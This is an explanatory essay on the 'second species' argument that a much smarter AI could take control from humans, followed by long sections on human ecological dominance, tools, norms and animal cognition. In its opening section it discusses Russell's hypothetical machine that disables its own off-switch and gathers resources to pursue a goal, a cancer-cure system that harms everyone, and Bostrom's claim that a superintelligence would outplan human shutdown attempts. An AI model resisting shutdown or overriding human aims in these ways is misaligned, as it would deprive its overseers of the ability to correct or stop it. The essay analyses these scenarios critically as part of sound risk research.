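# Why humans dominate the planet, and whether control would pass to a much smarter system

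## What is the argument from human dominance?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do work for which people need their minds. Among those who worry about where it leads, a comparison between species is one of the most common reasons for concern. Humans decide what becomes of gorillas and tigers, and gorillas and tigers have no say over humans. Humans are also the cleverest animals on Earth. If people build a machine much cleverer than themselves, then, the machine may end up deciding what becomes of them. Many writers call this the second species argument, because it treats advanced AI as a second intelligent species on a planet that has so far had one. In steps:

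1. Humans prevail over the other species on Earth.
2. They prevail because of their superior cognitive ability.
3. AI may come to surpass human cognitive ability.
4. So humans may lose control to AI.

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart lay out nearly the same steps in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future). They take the first premise to mean that where humans and other animals want the same land for different uses, humans tend to get their way. They go further than the conclusion above by adding that the future would lose most of its value. That is a separate claim, because machines could in principle run the world and treat people well.

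In these steps, cognitive ability means what a mind can work out, learn and plan, apart from the tools and allies it has. General intelligence is cognitive ability that carries over to many kinds of task, including new ones. AI Impacts lists the objection that a calculator does sums better than any human but does not dominate anyone. This objection fails because a calculator has no general intelligence. The same page includes a harder case. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it is not clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense. If dominance rose in step with intelligence, we would expect more intelligent animals to dominate less intelligent ones throughout the animal kingdom. A defender can answer that intelligence brings dominance only past some threshold, which humans alone have crossed. That may be true, but the evidence would then come from a single species,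 which is also unusual in other ways. For instance, humans hand down culture, and some critics think this explains their dominance.

Power is the ability to change one's surroundings to suit one's aims, by any means, such as strength, money or planning. Control is the ability to decide what happens and to correct it when it goes wrong, which requires more than having a large effect. In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) recalls Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and does not know how to make it stop. The apprentice has the power to set the broom to work but no control over what follows. Loss of control over AI is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that matter. People in that state could still be alive and even comfortable.

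### The premises that the short version leaves out

The conclusion that humans would lose control does not follow from the AI's greater ability alone. A machine could surpass every human at every mental task and only answer the questions people ask it. The conclusion also requires that the AI acts on its own aims, that those aims conflict with human aims, and that its advantage is large enough to overcome human resistance.

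The comparison with animals makes the need for aims easy to miss, because humans already had aims. Ngo (2020) acknowledges this need in *AGI safety from first principles*, the most careful statement of the argument among those considered here. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is general in the sense above.) He writes that human success also took a relentless drive to survive and thrive, without which intelligence would have got people nowhere. Evolution gave humans that drive, but knowing how intelligent a machine is doesn't settle whether training gives it anything similar.

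Some AI systems already take actions as well as answer questions. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes intelligent agents as systems that perceive and act in some environment, and notes that AI researchers have concentrated on building them for about two decades. People now use the term "AI agent" to mean an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software or other tools. In late 2026, the typical agent is a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text, connected to software that lets it take actions. If a person asks it to fix a fault in a program, for example, the agent opens the files, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again until the tests pass or it gives up. Companies use such agents mostly to write software, but also to search documents, deal with customers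 and carry out parts of research. These abilities still fall short of what the argument needs, because an agent can work for many hours on a task that a person gave it without having any aim that outlasts the task.

Russell thinks the distance between the two is smaller than it looks. Suppose a machine has the objective of fetching coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will work out that it can't fetch the coffee once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch. Nobody has to build in an instinct for self-preservation. The machine also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, because they help with almost any objective. This reasoning holds if the machine has a definite objective and no reservations about it. Russell's own remedy, described in a Cato Institute review of the book, is to build machines that are uncertain what people want, which gives them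 a reason to let people switch them off. Greater intelligence alone therefore does not give a machine the drive to stay switched on, which depends on how it is designed.

One reason the aims of humans and a smarter system might conflict is rivalry. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, says that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will have conflict. Russell argues that aims can conflict without rivalry. He imagines a superintelligent system, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, whose makers ask it to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because trials on everybody are the fastest way to test millions of compounds. The goal was noble, but the people who set it left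 out something they cared about. Russell traces the point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who by 1960 had concluded that people cannot define their true purposes correctly and completely. A real system might not be so literal, and Russell himself calls such scenarios unsubtle. They show that aims can conflict without malice, but not how often this would happen in practice.

A defender of the argument also has to say how much better than humans the AI would be, and at what. Russell claims as a general rule that when a person and a superintelligent machine have conflicting goals, the machine will achieve its goal. That may be true if the gap in ability is large enough. But a slightly better chess player still loses many games, and humans start with control of the power stations, the armies and the buildings that house the computers.

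Ngo writes the extra premises into the argument. In his version people build AIs much more intelligent than humans (call this A); those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals (B); their goals are misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people would not want (C); and this leads to the AIs gaining control of humanity's future (D), under conditions that he spells out. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

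P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C).

Ngo gives no figures, but he ranks the four claims by how confident he is in each, assuming the ones before it in the argument are true. He is most confident in A, then D, then C, and least in B. He therefore has the most doubt about whether the machines would have large aims of their own, and he worries that he may have relied too much on the human case there. If we invent probabilities that fit this ranking, such as 0.9 for A, 0.8 for D, 0.7 for C and 0.6 for B, their product is about 0.3. Someone can thus think each claim more likely than not and still think the conclusion is probably false. That would still leave a 30% chance that humanity loses control of its future, which few people would find reassuring. The product is also not the total chance of disaster from AI, since Ngo says that his argument does not cover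 every source of risk. For example, it leaves out misuse by people.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The argument looks stronger than it is when the meaning of "intelligence" shifts partway through, and even able people make this mistake. In the public talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2015) begins by comparing Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their brains are much alike, and only about 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor. Bostrom infers that a few fairly minor changes in the mind took our line from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles. He then places AI on the same scale, where it passes the mouse, the chimpanzee and the village idiot, and shortly afterwards Witten. Up to this point he uses "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability, but some minutes later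 he asks his audience to think of it as "a process that steers the future" into a particular set of configurations.

Witten's example shows why a high place on the first scale does not imply a high place on the second. He is at the top of the first scale, but he does not steer the future. He works on string theory, while people with far less gift for physics command armies and set taxes. A machine that surpasses him on that scale has so far shown only that it can work out more than he can. An argument that it would therefore control the world changes the meaning of "more intelligent than Witten" to "better than anyone at steering the future".

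The argument avoids this problem if it uses one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If intelligence means success at reaching goals, the premise that humans prevail because they are the most intelligent comes close to repeating that they prevail, and the premise that AI may become more intelligent than humans already contains most of the conclusion. If intelligence means cognitive ability, evidence could bear on both premises, but the step from ability to control needs its own support, which a definition cannot provide. Bostrom supports that step with his view that a superintelligence would invent technologies quickly and anticipate human countermeasures.

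The slip is easy to make because AI researchers have long defined intelligence by its results. Russell judges how intelligent a person or a machine is by how likely its actions are to bring about its goals. The AI researcher Shane Legg similarly defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. When Ngo paraphrased Legg's definition as doing well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, a reader of his report pointed out the difference. The reader objected that Legg's definition makes intelligence good for its owner automatically, when we would like to find out whether it is. His example was an agent that wins others' trust because it can prove it is rather dim. Judged by results, that agent is the smarter one, which seems odd. Ngo replied that he had only meant to make Legg's definition more accessible, but he agreed that it would be more useful to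 define intelligence by what goes on in the mind (planning, abstraction and so on). In his conclusion, "more intelligent" means much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. This describes cognitive ability and leaves open whether a more intelligent system would gain control.

### How people have stated it

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, which is reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler wrote that machines develop as living things do, but much faster, and that their usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He argued that people were building the creature that would succeed them as the dominant one on earth. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are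 to people, and would probably be better off for it. In his account, machines gain this position without conquest, as more people each day spend their lives tending them, until people can no longer do without them. Butler ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people had already begun to serve the machines.

It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it, because two years later he argued against himself in the same newspaper. Butler wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as beings with a life of their own and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He described them as limbs that people add to their bodies. An umbrella is one, he argued, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. The two letters differ over whether machines could have aims of their own, and people still disagree about this. If AI is an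 added limb, a more capable AI makes its owner more powerful, and there is no separate party to take control.

In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, observed that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

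Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave a reason to expect a wide gap between machines and people. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design better machines still. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, opened the paper by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition contains the whole problem of control, yet Russell, who reprints the paragraph, remarks that people who discuss it usually leave the caveats out.

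Bostrom challenged Turing's safeguard, the off switch, by asking why chimpanzees or Neanderthals never switched humanity off, though they had reason to. His answer is that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do so much better. This is the sharpest short version of the argument, and it shows that having an off switch is different from being able to use it. The parallel is looser than it sounds, however, because chimpanzees did not make humans, never inspected them beforehand, and could not decide where they would live or what they would be allowed to touch. The comparison fits best once a capable system with a reason to resist is already at large.

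Russell adds the maker's point of view by comparing humans with gorillas. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute review, he says that the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, but people have some say over AI, as Russell remarks elsewhere in the book.

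Ngo named the argument a year later and split it into premises that people could dispute one at a time. In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead reduced it to a premise and a reaction. In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, he says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this very far from airtight but says he likes it as an intuition pump, a picture that gets people thinking. His wording avoids the double meaning of "intelligence" by referring to power from the start, but it assumes that the machines would be more powerful than humans, which the longer versions are meant to prove.

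## In what sense do humans control the planet?

The argument begins with the premise that humans dominate the other species on Earth. Ecologists have quantified this dominance, mostly by estimating mass. Their figures measure how much people have changed the planet, but something can change a planet without controlling it.

### Weighing the living world

In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass, or total mass, of each group of living things. They counted only carbon so that differences in water content would not distort the comparison. They estimated a total of about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, including 450 billion in plants, 70 billion in bacteria and 2 billion in animals. Humans account for 0.06 billion tonnes, or about 0.01% of the total.

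Humans stand out far more when compared only with other mammals. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that, counting the water in their bodies, humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and livestock 630 million, against 40 million for wild mammals in the sea and 20 million for those on land. The human figure is easy to calculate by multiplying roughly eight billion people by an average of 50 kilograms. The wild figures are much less certain because, as Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains, the researchers had total population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and used a statistical model for the others.

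Critics led by Santini instead scaled up from local population densities and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. The census team replied in *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) that this method gives implausibly large populations, and that ten species account for about 85% of the higher total. The dispute matters to conservationists, but even if wild land mammals weighed 55 million tonnes, wild mammals on land and at sea together would still be less than a tenth of all mammals by mass.

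Most of this imbalance is recent. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025) reports that the total mass of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million today. Over the same period, the mass of humans and their domesticated animals rose to about 1.1 billion tonnes, from roughly 200 million according to Our World in Data. The total mass of all mammals is now several times what it was before farming. Fertiliser, fossil fuel and high-yield crops make this increase possible.

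Estimates of the world before humans are even less reliable. The usual baseline comes from a 2008 paper by Barnosky, who said he used the inputs that seemed most reasonable to him. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the media and campaigners have largely ignored how uncertain this baseline is. If the old herds were bigger than Barnosky assumed, people have added less to the total mass of mammals than the usual figure implies, but have displaced more wild mammals.

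Weight is an odd measure of dominance. Cattle make up 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans at 36%, but they don't control the planet. Termites and Antarctic krill each weigh about as much as humanity. The mass of livestock is evidence of human power only because we also know that people breed the animals, feed them and decide when they die.

### Plant growth, concrete and the lost giants

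A better measure looks at what people leave for everything else. Nearly all animals live, directly or through their prey, on what plants grow. Ecologists call a year's growth net primary production (NPP), and they call the part that people take or prevent its human appropriation (HANPP). *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* gives the calculation:

HANPP = (potential NPP − actual NPP) + (actual NPP − NPP left after harvest).

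Potential net primary production (NPP) is the amount of plant matter that would grow each year under today's climate if nobody used the land. Suppose a forest would grow 100 units a year, and the wheat field that replaced it grows 80. The farmer's harvest removes or kills 50 of those, which leaves 30 for other creatures. People have then appropriated 70 units, 20 by changing the land and 50 by harvesting.

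The share of the planet's plant growth that people appropriate doubled in the 20th century, according to Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*. This share, known as HANPP, includes both the growth people use and the growth lost because of how they use land. The Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) puts it at 30%, three times the limit it treats as safe. In some regions it is 60% to 100%, according to earlier work cited in *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss*. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state* (2025) reports that 60% of land is outside the safe zone for the functioning of local plant life, and that 38% is at high risk. Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation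 of net primary production*, call HANPP a prominent measure of "human domination of the biosphere". It is closer than weight to the everyday meaning of domination because it measures what other species go without. But it counts growth lost to ruined soil the same as growth people eat, so a high figure can reflect bad management as well as power.

The things people have built now weigh about as much as all living things. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, added up the mass of solid objects in use, mostly concrete and gravel, and compared it with the dry mass of living things. In 1900 the objects weighed about 3% as much as living things. Their mass has since doubled roughly every 20 years, and it matched that of living things in 2020, give or take six years. If the water in living things is included, the two become equal in about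 2037. Buildings and infrastructure alone outweigh all trees and shrubs, and the world's plastic weighs twice as much as its animals. People have also roughly halved the mass of plants since farming began.

The oldest large human effect on the planet is the loss of big mammals as people spread from Africa across the other continents. Ritchie (2021) puts the loss at more than 178 large mammal species. Bar-On and colleagues say that around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms went extinct between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago.

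Researchers still dispute how much of this people caused, because the climate was changing too. The last ice age ended during this period, and forest and bog replaced much of the open grassland that fed the large grazers. Those who blame people argue that the same kinds of animals had survived earlier swings between cold and warm, and that the losses in Australia and the Americas tended to follow the arrival of humans. Others blame the climate, arguing that direct evidence of hunting is scarce and that the dates are often too imprecise to establish the order of events. The two causes could also have worked together, since a herd that has lost its pasture is easier to hunt to extinction. Bar-On and colleagues say only that human activity "contributed", which seems about right.

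Even if people caused nearly all of the extinctions of large animals, they may not have meant to. Large animals breed slowly. If births exceed natural deaths by 3% of a herd each year and hunters take 5%, the herd halves about every 35 years. Hunters who killed a few animals a year for food could have wiped out a continent's large animals over centuries without anyone even noticing.

### Where human control runs out

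Bacteria together weigh more than a thousand times as much as humans. Even if that estimate is off by a factor of ten, they still far outweigh us. About nine-tenths of bacterial mass lies deep underground, mostly in aquifers and below the seafloor, where people can do little to affect it. Insects, crustaceans and their relatives together weigh about twenty times as much as humans. People can keep insects off a field for a season, but the insects that survive each insecticide breed, and their descendants tolerate it better.

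People have fought pathogens harder than almost any other living thing, with mixed results. They eradicated smallpox, but malaria has persisted through a century of campaigns against it, and in 2020 a new coronavirus spread around the world even as governments closed their borders. Neither the malaria parasite nor the coronavirus has any cognitive ability. They persist because they multiply so fast that even when nearly all of them are killed, the survivors can soon replace them.

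Climate change also shows the limits of human control. It is among the largest effects people have had on the planet, but it is an unintended by-product of burning coal, oil and gas for heat, travel and manufacturing. Governments have promised for decades to stop it but haven't yet succeeded.

Affecting the biosphere, winning conflicts and steering are three different things. A species affects the biosphere when it makes a difference to it, whether or not it wants to. More than two billion years ago, bacteria, which want nothing, began to fill the air with oxygen, and this altered the conditions of life at least as deeply as people have. Winning a conflict means getting one's way against a particular opponent who needs the same land, food or water. Steering is control in the strict sense, and it includes correcting an outcome that goes wrong.

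The history of whaling shows three senses of control: having large effects, winning conflicts and steering outcomes. Marine mammals weighed about 130 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh about 40 million now, largely because of industrial hunting, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. The whalers also won every serious conflict with the whales. But they did not steer the outcome in any useful sense, since they destroyed the stock their own trade depended on. Governments did steer it later, when they banned the commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago. The ban only partly worked, because the killing mostly stopped but the populations are still far from recovered.

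On a larger scale, humans have steered the planet poorly. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* reports that species are dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the natural rate, and treats habitat destruction as a symptom of a wider failure, in which societies have built up factories, roads and skills while running down the natural assets they also depend on. Humanity is unlikely to have done this on purpose, which suggests that it does not really control the biosphere.

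### Is there anyone in control?

It may be a mistake to speak of "humanity" as controlling the planet. In *Tool use and intelligence*, a published conversation with fellow researcher Lukas Gloor, Baumann disputes the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. He replies that a lone human without technology and a lion "rule the Earth equally little". Gloor answers with the extinction of the large mammals across several continents, which he calls a fairly large "accomplishment" at the scale of the species. Baumann says this makes him uneasy, because a species is not an agent and we can't model it as one. In his account, humans came to fill the ecological niche of a technological civilisation, which changed the environment for other animals, and some died out because they were not adapted to it.

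I think Baumann is right about the mammoths and the climate, where no one was in a position to decide. His argument is weaker where somebody did decide. The governments that banned commercial whaling were agents in the ordinary sense, and so is a farmer who shoots a wolf. "Humanity controls the planet" then means that a great many people, firms and states each have some control over part of it. They often work against one another, and nobody controls their combined results.

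The survival of gorillas depends on what loggers, park rangers, farmers and ministers do, while almost nothing in those people's lives depends on what gorillas do. This is true even if nobody coordinates those people, has a plan for gorillas or thinks about them at all. Russell's phrase about gorillas having no future beyond what humans allow is slightly misleading, because "allow" suggests that someone gave permission.

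### The sense that the argument about AI needs

Physical effects as large as those of concrete or carbon dioxide are neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of control the argument is about. AI could transform farming, medicine and war while people kept the ability to correct it and switch it off, and AI systems could prevail over people without physical effects that large. The argument also doesn't need humans to steer the planet, and its first premise would be false if it claimed they did.

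The argument rests on the ability to win conflicts and the dependence that follows when one side nearly always wins. People have that advantage over tigers, whales and gorillas. This premise is more modest than "humans control the Earth", and the evidence for it is good where large animals are concerned. It also answers the objection that people have no control to lose because they never controlled the planet. Gorillas lost out to a species that did not control the planet, and by the same reasoning many AI systems with no common plan could in principle crowd people out.

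Humans have an uneven record in conflicts with other species. They beat tigers but not bacteria, though they are far cleverer than both, so greater cognitive ability doesn't decide every conflict. Size, speed of breeding and ease of hiding also matter. People are much more like tigers than bacteria in all of these respects, which would put them at a disadvantage against a smarter opponent.

If people lost this position, other species would not automatically get the planet back. Whales depend on a whaling ban that people maintain, and cattle are so numerous because people eat them. AI systems that prevailed over humans might not care about whales or cattle, and the argument gives no reason to expect them to restore the forests.

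If control passed to machines, people would no longer prevail when both needed the same land, electricity or water. They would also lose the chance to correct their own mistakes, as they began to do with whaling. They would not lose control of microbes or the weather, which they never had. The loss would matter more than it would have for a band of hunters, because eight billion people cannot live on what grows wild. A party that could overrule them about fertiliser, fuel and farmland would decide how many of them ate, much as farmers now decide how many cattle there are.

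## How do tools and rules give a species control?

An unarmed person would lose a fight with a tiger, yet people decide where tigers may live, using rifles, fences and park boundaries. A rifle is a tool, meaning an object or procedure that someone makes or keeps because it extends what its user can do. A park boundary is a rule, a general instruction of the form "in cases like this, do that", which one mind can follow alone or a group can share. Thinking alone doesn't move anything, so if cognitive ability explains human dominance, it does so largely through tools and rules.

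### What a tool saves

Somebody once had to work out that a sharp flake of stone cuts hide better than teeth do. Anyone who owns or borrows such a flake can cut hide without working that out again, because the tool stores the solution. A method, such as soaking a poisonous root until it is safe to eat, is also a tool in this sense, although it is not an object.

Tools save even more time when people use them to make other tools. Suppose a digging stick takes ten hours to make with hands and teeth but one hour with a stone blade, and the blade takes two hours to make. Ten sticks then take 12 hours instead of 100. The blade also cuts meat, hide and reeds, so a better way of making blades speeds up all the work that needs a blade.

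The bow and arrow shows how long such a chain can get. *Thinking a bow-and-arrow set*, by Lombard and Haidle (2012), examines the thinking needed to make bows and stone-tipped arrows. *Archery's signature* dates the first bows to arguably 61,700 years ago. That date is uncertain because wood and string rarely survive, so archaeologists infer most early bows from their stone points.

To make a bow and arrow, the maker typically starts by striking sharp flakes from a large stone with a hammerstone. The maker uses one flake to cut a stave of springy wood, lets the stave dry, and scrapes it until both halves bend equally. The string is tightly twisted sinew or plant fibre. The arrow's shaft is a reed or thin shoot, straightened over warm embers and notched at one end for the string. Its tip is another stone flake. To attach the tip, the maker warms plant gum over a fire, thickens it with a powder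 such as ground ochre, sets the flake in it, and binds the joint with sinew. Most of these steps don't help the maker get food until the last one is done.

The maker also has to keep several rules in mind:

- Scrape the stave where it bends too little, never where it bends too much.
- Leave the side that will face away from the archer uncut, because that side stretches and a nick can start a crack.
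- Keep the glue out of the flame, or it will turn brittle.
- Match the stiffness of the shaft to the strength of the bow, or the arrow will buckle and fly wide.

Each rule applies to every stave or pot of glue the maker handles. The rule about stiffness concerns the fit between two tools, so nobody could learn it by studying the bow or the arrow alone. Lombard and Haidle call such pairs complementary tool sets. In their account, using two tools together gives each one properties that nobody could have conceived of otherwise, and gives the user more options. For example, an archer can keep the bow and change the arrow, using a blunt tip for birds and a sharp one for antelope.

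An arm can throw a light stick only as fast as the arm can move, but a bow can shoot it faster. The archer draws the string slowly, storing energy in the bent wood, which releases it in a small fraction of a second. Hunters can then kill from far enough away that many animals have not yet started to run.

Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and use them to compare hunting weapons, from the stabbing spear to the poisoned arrow. A hunter with a stabbing spear sees cause and effect at the same moment. Poison works out of sight, and a large animal may take hours to die, so the hunter has to follow its tracks in expectation of an effect that has not happened yet. Gärdenfors and Lombard infer this thinking from the weapons, since nobody can test the hunters. People capable of inventing a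 tool also don't always have it. *What happened to the human mind after the Howiesons Poort?*, which takes its title from a stone-tool tradition in southern Africa, argues that people there may have invented the bow and later stopped using it, although they were as human as anyone alive today.

### Rules in the head

A rule saves effort because it applies to many cases, including new ones. Grammar is the clearest example. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) estimates that a speaker can choose from about ten words at each position in a sentence. This allows about 10²⁰ different 20-word sentences, far more than anyone could memorise, but a child who has learned the words and the rules can understand nearly any of them.

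Rules like the bow-maker's depend on categories ("springy wood") and on beliefs about cause and effect ("a nick starts a crack"). Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, accept that animals learn a lot about relations they can perceive, such as one thing being larger than another. They think that only humans relate one relation to another. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds and dogs look nothing alike. With this ability, a person who sees a bent sapling whip back might notice that it could throw a stick the way an arm throws a spear.

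The usual test for animals shows them a pair of identical pictures, AA, and rewards them for choosing BB over CD. When the first pair differs, as in EF, the right choice is another pair that differs. Apes have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions of it with more pictures. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any idea of sameness, by judging how much variety each display contains and choosing the display with a similar amount. A standard measure of variety is entropy,

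H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the display that picture i takes up. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4, and two different pictures have an entropy of only 1. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find the test easy with sixteen pictures and hard with two.

Penn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fagot and colleagues tried this with two baboons and two people. All four learned the task with sixteen pictures. With only two pictures, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still chose correctly when the pictures matched, but did no better than chance when the pictures differed. This is good evidence about how these two baboons solved the problem, but weak support for Penn and colleagues' much broader claim that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of such reasoning in all nonhuman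 animals. If an animal can pass the test without the concept, passing shows neither that it has the concept nor that it lacks it.

The journal printed replies alongside the paper. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals given those experiences might get further toward it. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, finds the evidence of a gap convincing but asks whether it comes from external systems of symbols, such as words. If so, part of what looks like a better brain is a tool that children get from adults. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of all our close relatives, and says it is too early to trace the difference to a single trait.

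That last reply matters for the second species argument. A defender of the argument needs a threshold to explain why only humans dominate, and the theory of Penn and colleagues would supply one. But if the gap exists only because the species in between have died out, mental ability may have increased gradually with no threshold, and we can't determine which happened from living species.

### Crows, apes and small children

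Other animals make tools too. New Caledonian crows shape twigs into hooks and cut strips from stiff leaves to pull grubs out of holes. Chimpanzees strip stems to fish for termites, and some crack nuts with a stone hammer and anvil, a simple complementary tool set. But both animals do most of their shaping with beak, hands or teeth, so their chains of manufacture are short. A bow-maker's chain is longer because it includes a hammerstone, a flake, a fire and a pot of glue.

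*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested where human children differ from apes. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks covered space, quantity and cause. The social tasks covered learning from others, communicating, and understanding what others see or intend. The figures below are percentages of correct responses.

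| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution someone has shown | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following another's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |

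The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall and were much worse at using a stick, but they were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Herrmann and colleagues propose that children start with special social skills and use them to learn other skills from the people around them. They conclude that humans did not simply evolve more general intelligence, because that should have put the children equally far ahead on physical and social tasks.

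The result is weaker evidence against general intelligence than that conclusion suggests. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them, so equal scores at this age are little guide to how the adults would compare. The apes also had to learn from a member of another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that this matters, and that the apes were bolder than the children in the test setting. They also concede that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better on several physical tasks that required judging a cause before acting. That interpretation would bring their view closer to that of Penn and colleagues.

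Young chimpanzees seemed to beat human adults on a memory task reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007). The study tested three chimpanzee mothers and one offspring of each. Numerals flashed up on a touchscreen, white squares covered them, and the animal had to touch the squares in numerical order. The young chimpanzees reportedly remembered the numerals better than human adults did on the same apparatus. The best of them, Ayumu, could recall five numerals in order after seeing them for about a fifth of a second.

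But the comparison was unfair. Ayumu had practised extensively and the people had not practised at all, as Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson noted in a 2010 reply that Collins quotes in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*. When other researchers let people practise, the people matched or beat him. The review *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) reports that the same line of research found chimpanzees weaker at other tasks, including imitation. Even if Ayumu did have the better memory, people can make up for that by writing things down.

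### Rules between people

A hunter who follows a wounded antelope into the next valley may find a stranger cutting it up. If both accept that an animal belongs to whoever's arrow hit it first, they can settle the matter by looking at the arrow. Without a shared rule, they would have to bargain or fight. A group of 100 people would need 4,950 separate agreements (100 × 99 / 2) to cover every pair, but one shared rule can replace them all.

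A norm is a rule that people expect one another to keep, and each of them may gain by breaking it while the rest keep it. Punishment can remove that gain. If stealing a catch is worth 10 to the thief and one theft in four is discovered, any penalty above 40 means that thieves lose on average. But punishing someone takes effort and may be dangerous, so everybody would rather leave it to somebody else. Pinker argues that people punish anyway because of emotions such as anger at cheats, and that gossip makes people suffer for a bad reputation. Penn and colleagues list punishing strangers for breaking rules among the things that only humans do. A group that can punish rule-breakers can sometimes restrain even its strongest member.

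Property is a rule about who may use what, and it makes long projects worthwhile. A farmer who expects to keep the harvest will plant in spring and wait. Law makes punishment the job of particular people and makes the penalties known to everyone beforehand. Writing lets a rule or a debt outlast the memory of those who agreed to it, and so bind people who never met them. None of this comes easily. Pinker notes that people left to themselves bring the habits of family and clan into offices and governments, which leads to nepotism and too much deference to whoever is in charge.

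Harpoons alone gave whalers no control over what happened to the whales. Governments gained some control through a rule, the ban on whaling, but it worked only to the extent that whalers obeyed it.

A written rule has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it, but a computer can apply rules by itself. A bank's computer can refuse a card payment within a second under a rule that the staff wrote months earlier. This takes very little effort, but it also removes the clerk who might have noticed that the customer was on holiday. People keep control of such a system only if somebody sees its mistakes and can change its rules. That is harder with a large language model, because its makers did not write most of the rules it follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output improves, and engineers can so far explain only a small part of what those numbers do.

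### The cognitive niche

In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans live in the "cognitive niche", a niche being the role a species occupies in its ecosystem. Pinker develops the idea from the fact that nearly every food except fruit is part of an organism that would do better to keep it. Animals evolve speed or armour to protect themselves, and plants evolve poisons. Most of their enemies can overcome these defences only by evolving over many generations, but people can reason about causes and work together to invent a new trap within a season, before the prey can evolve a defence.

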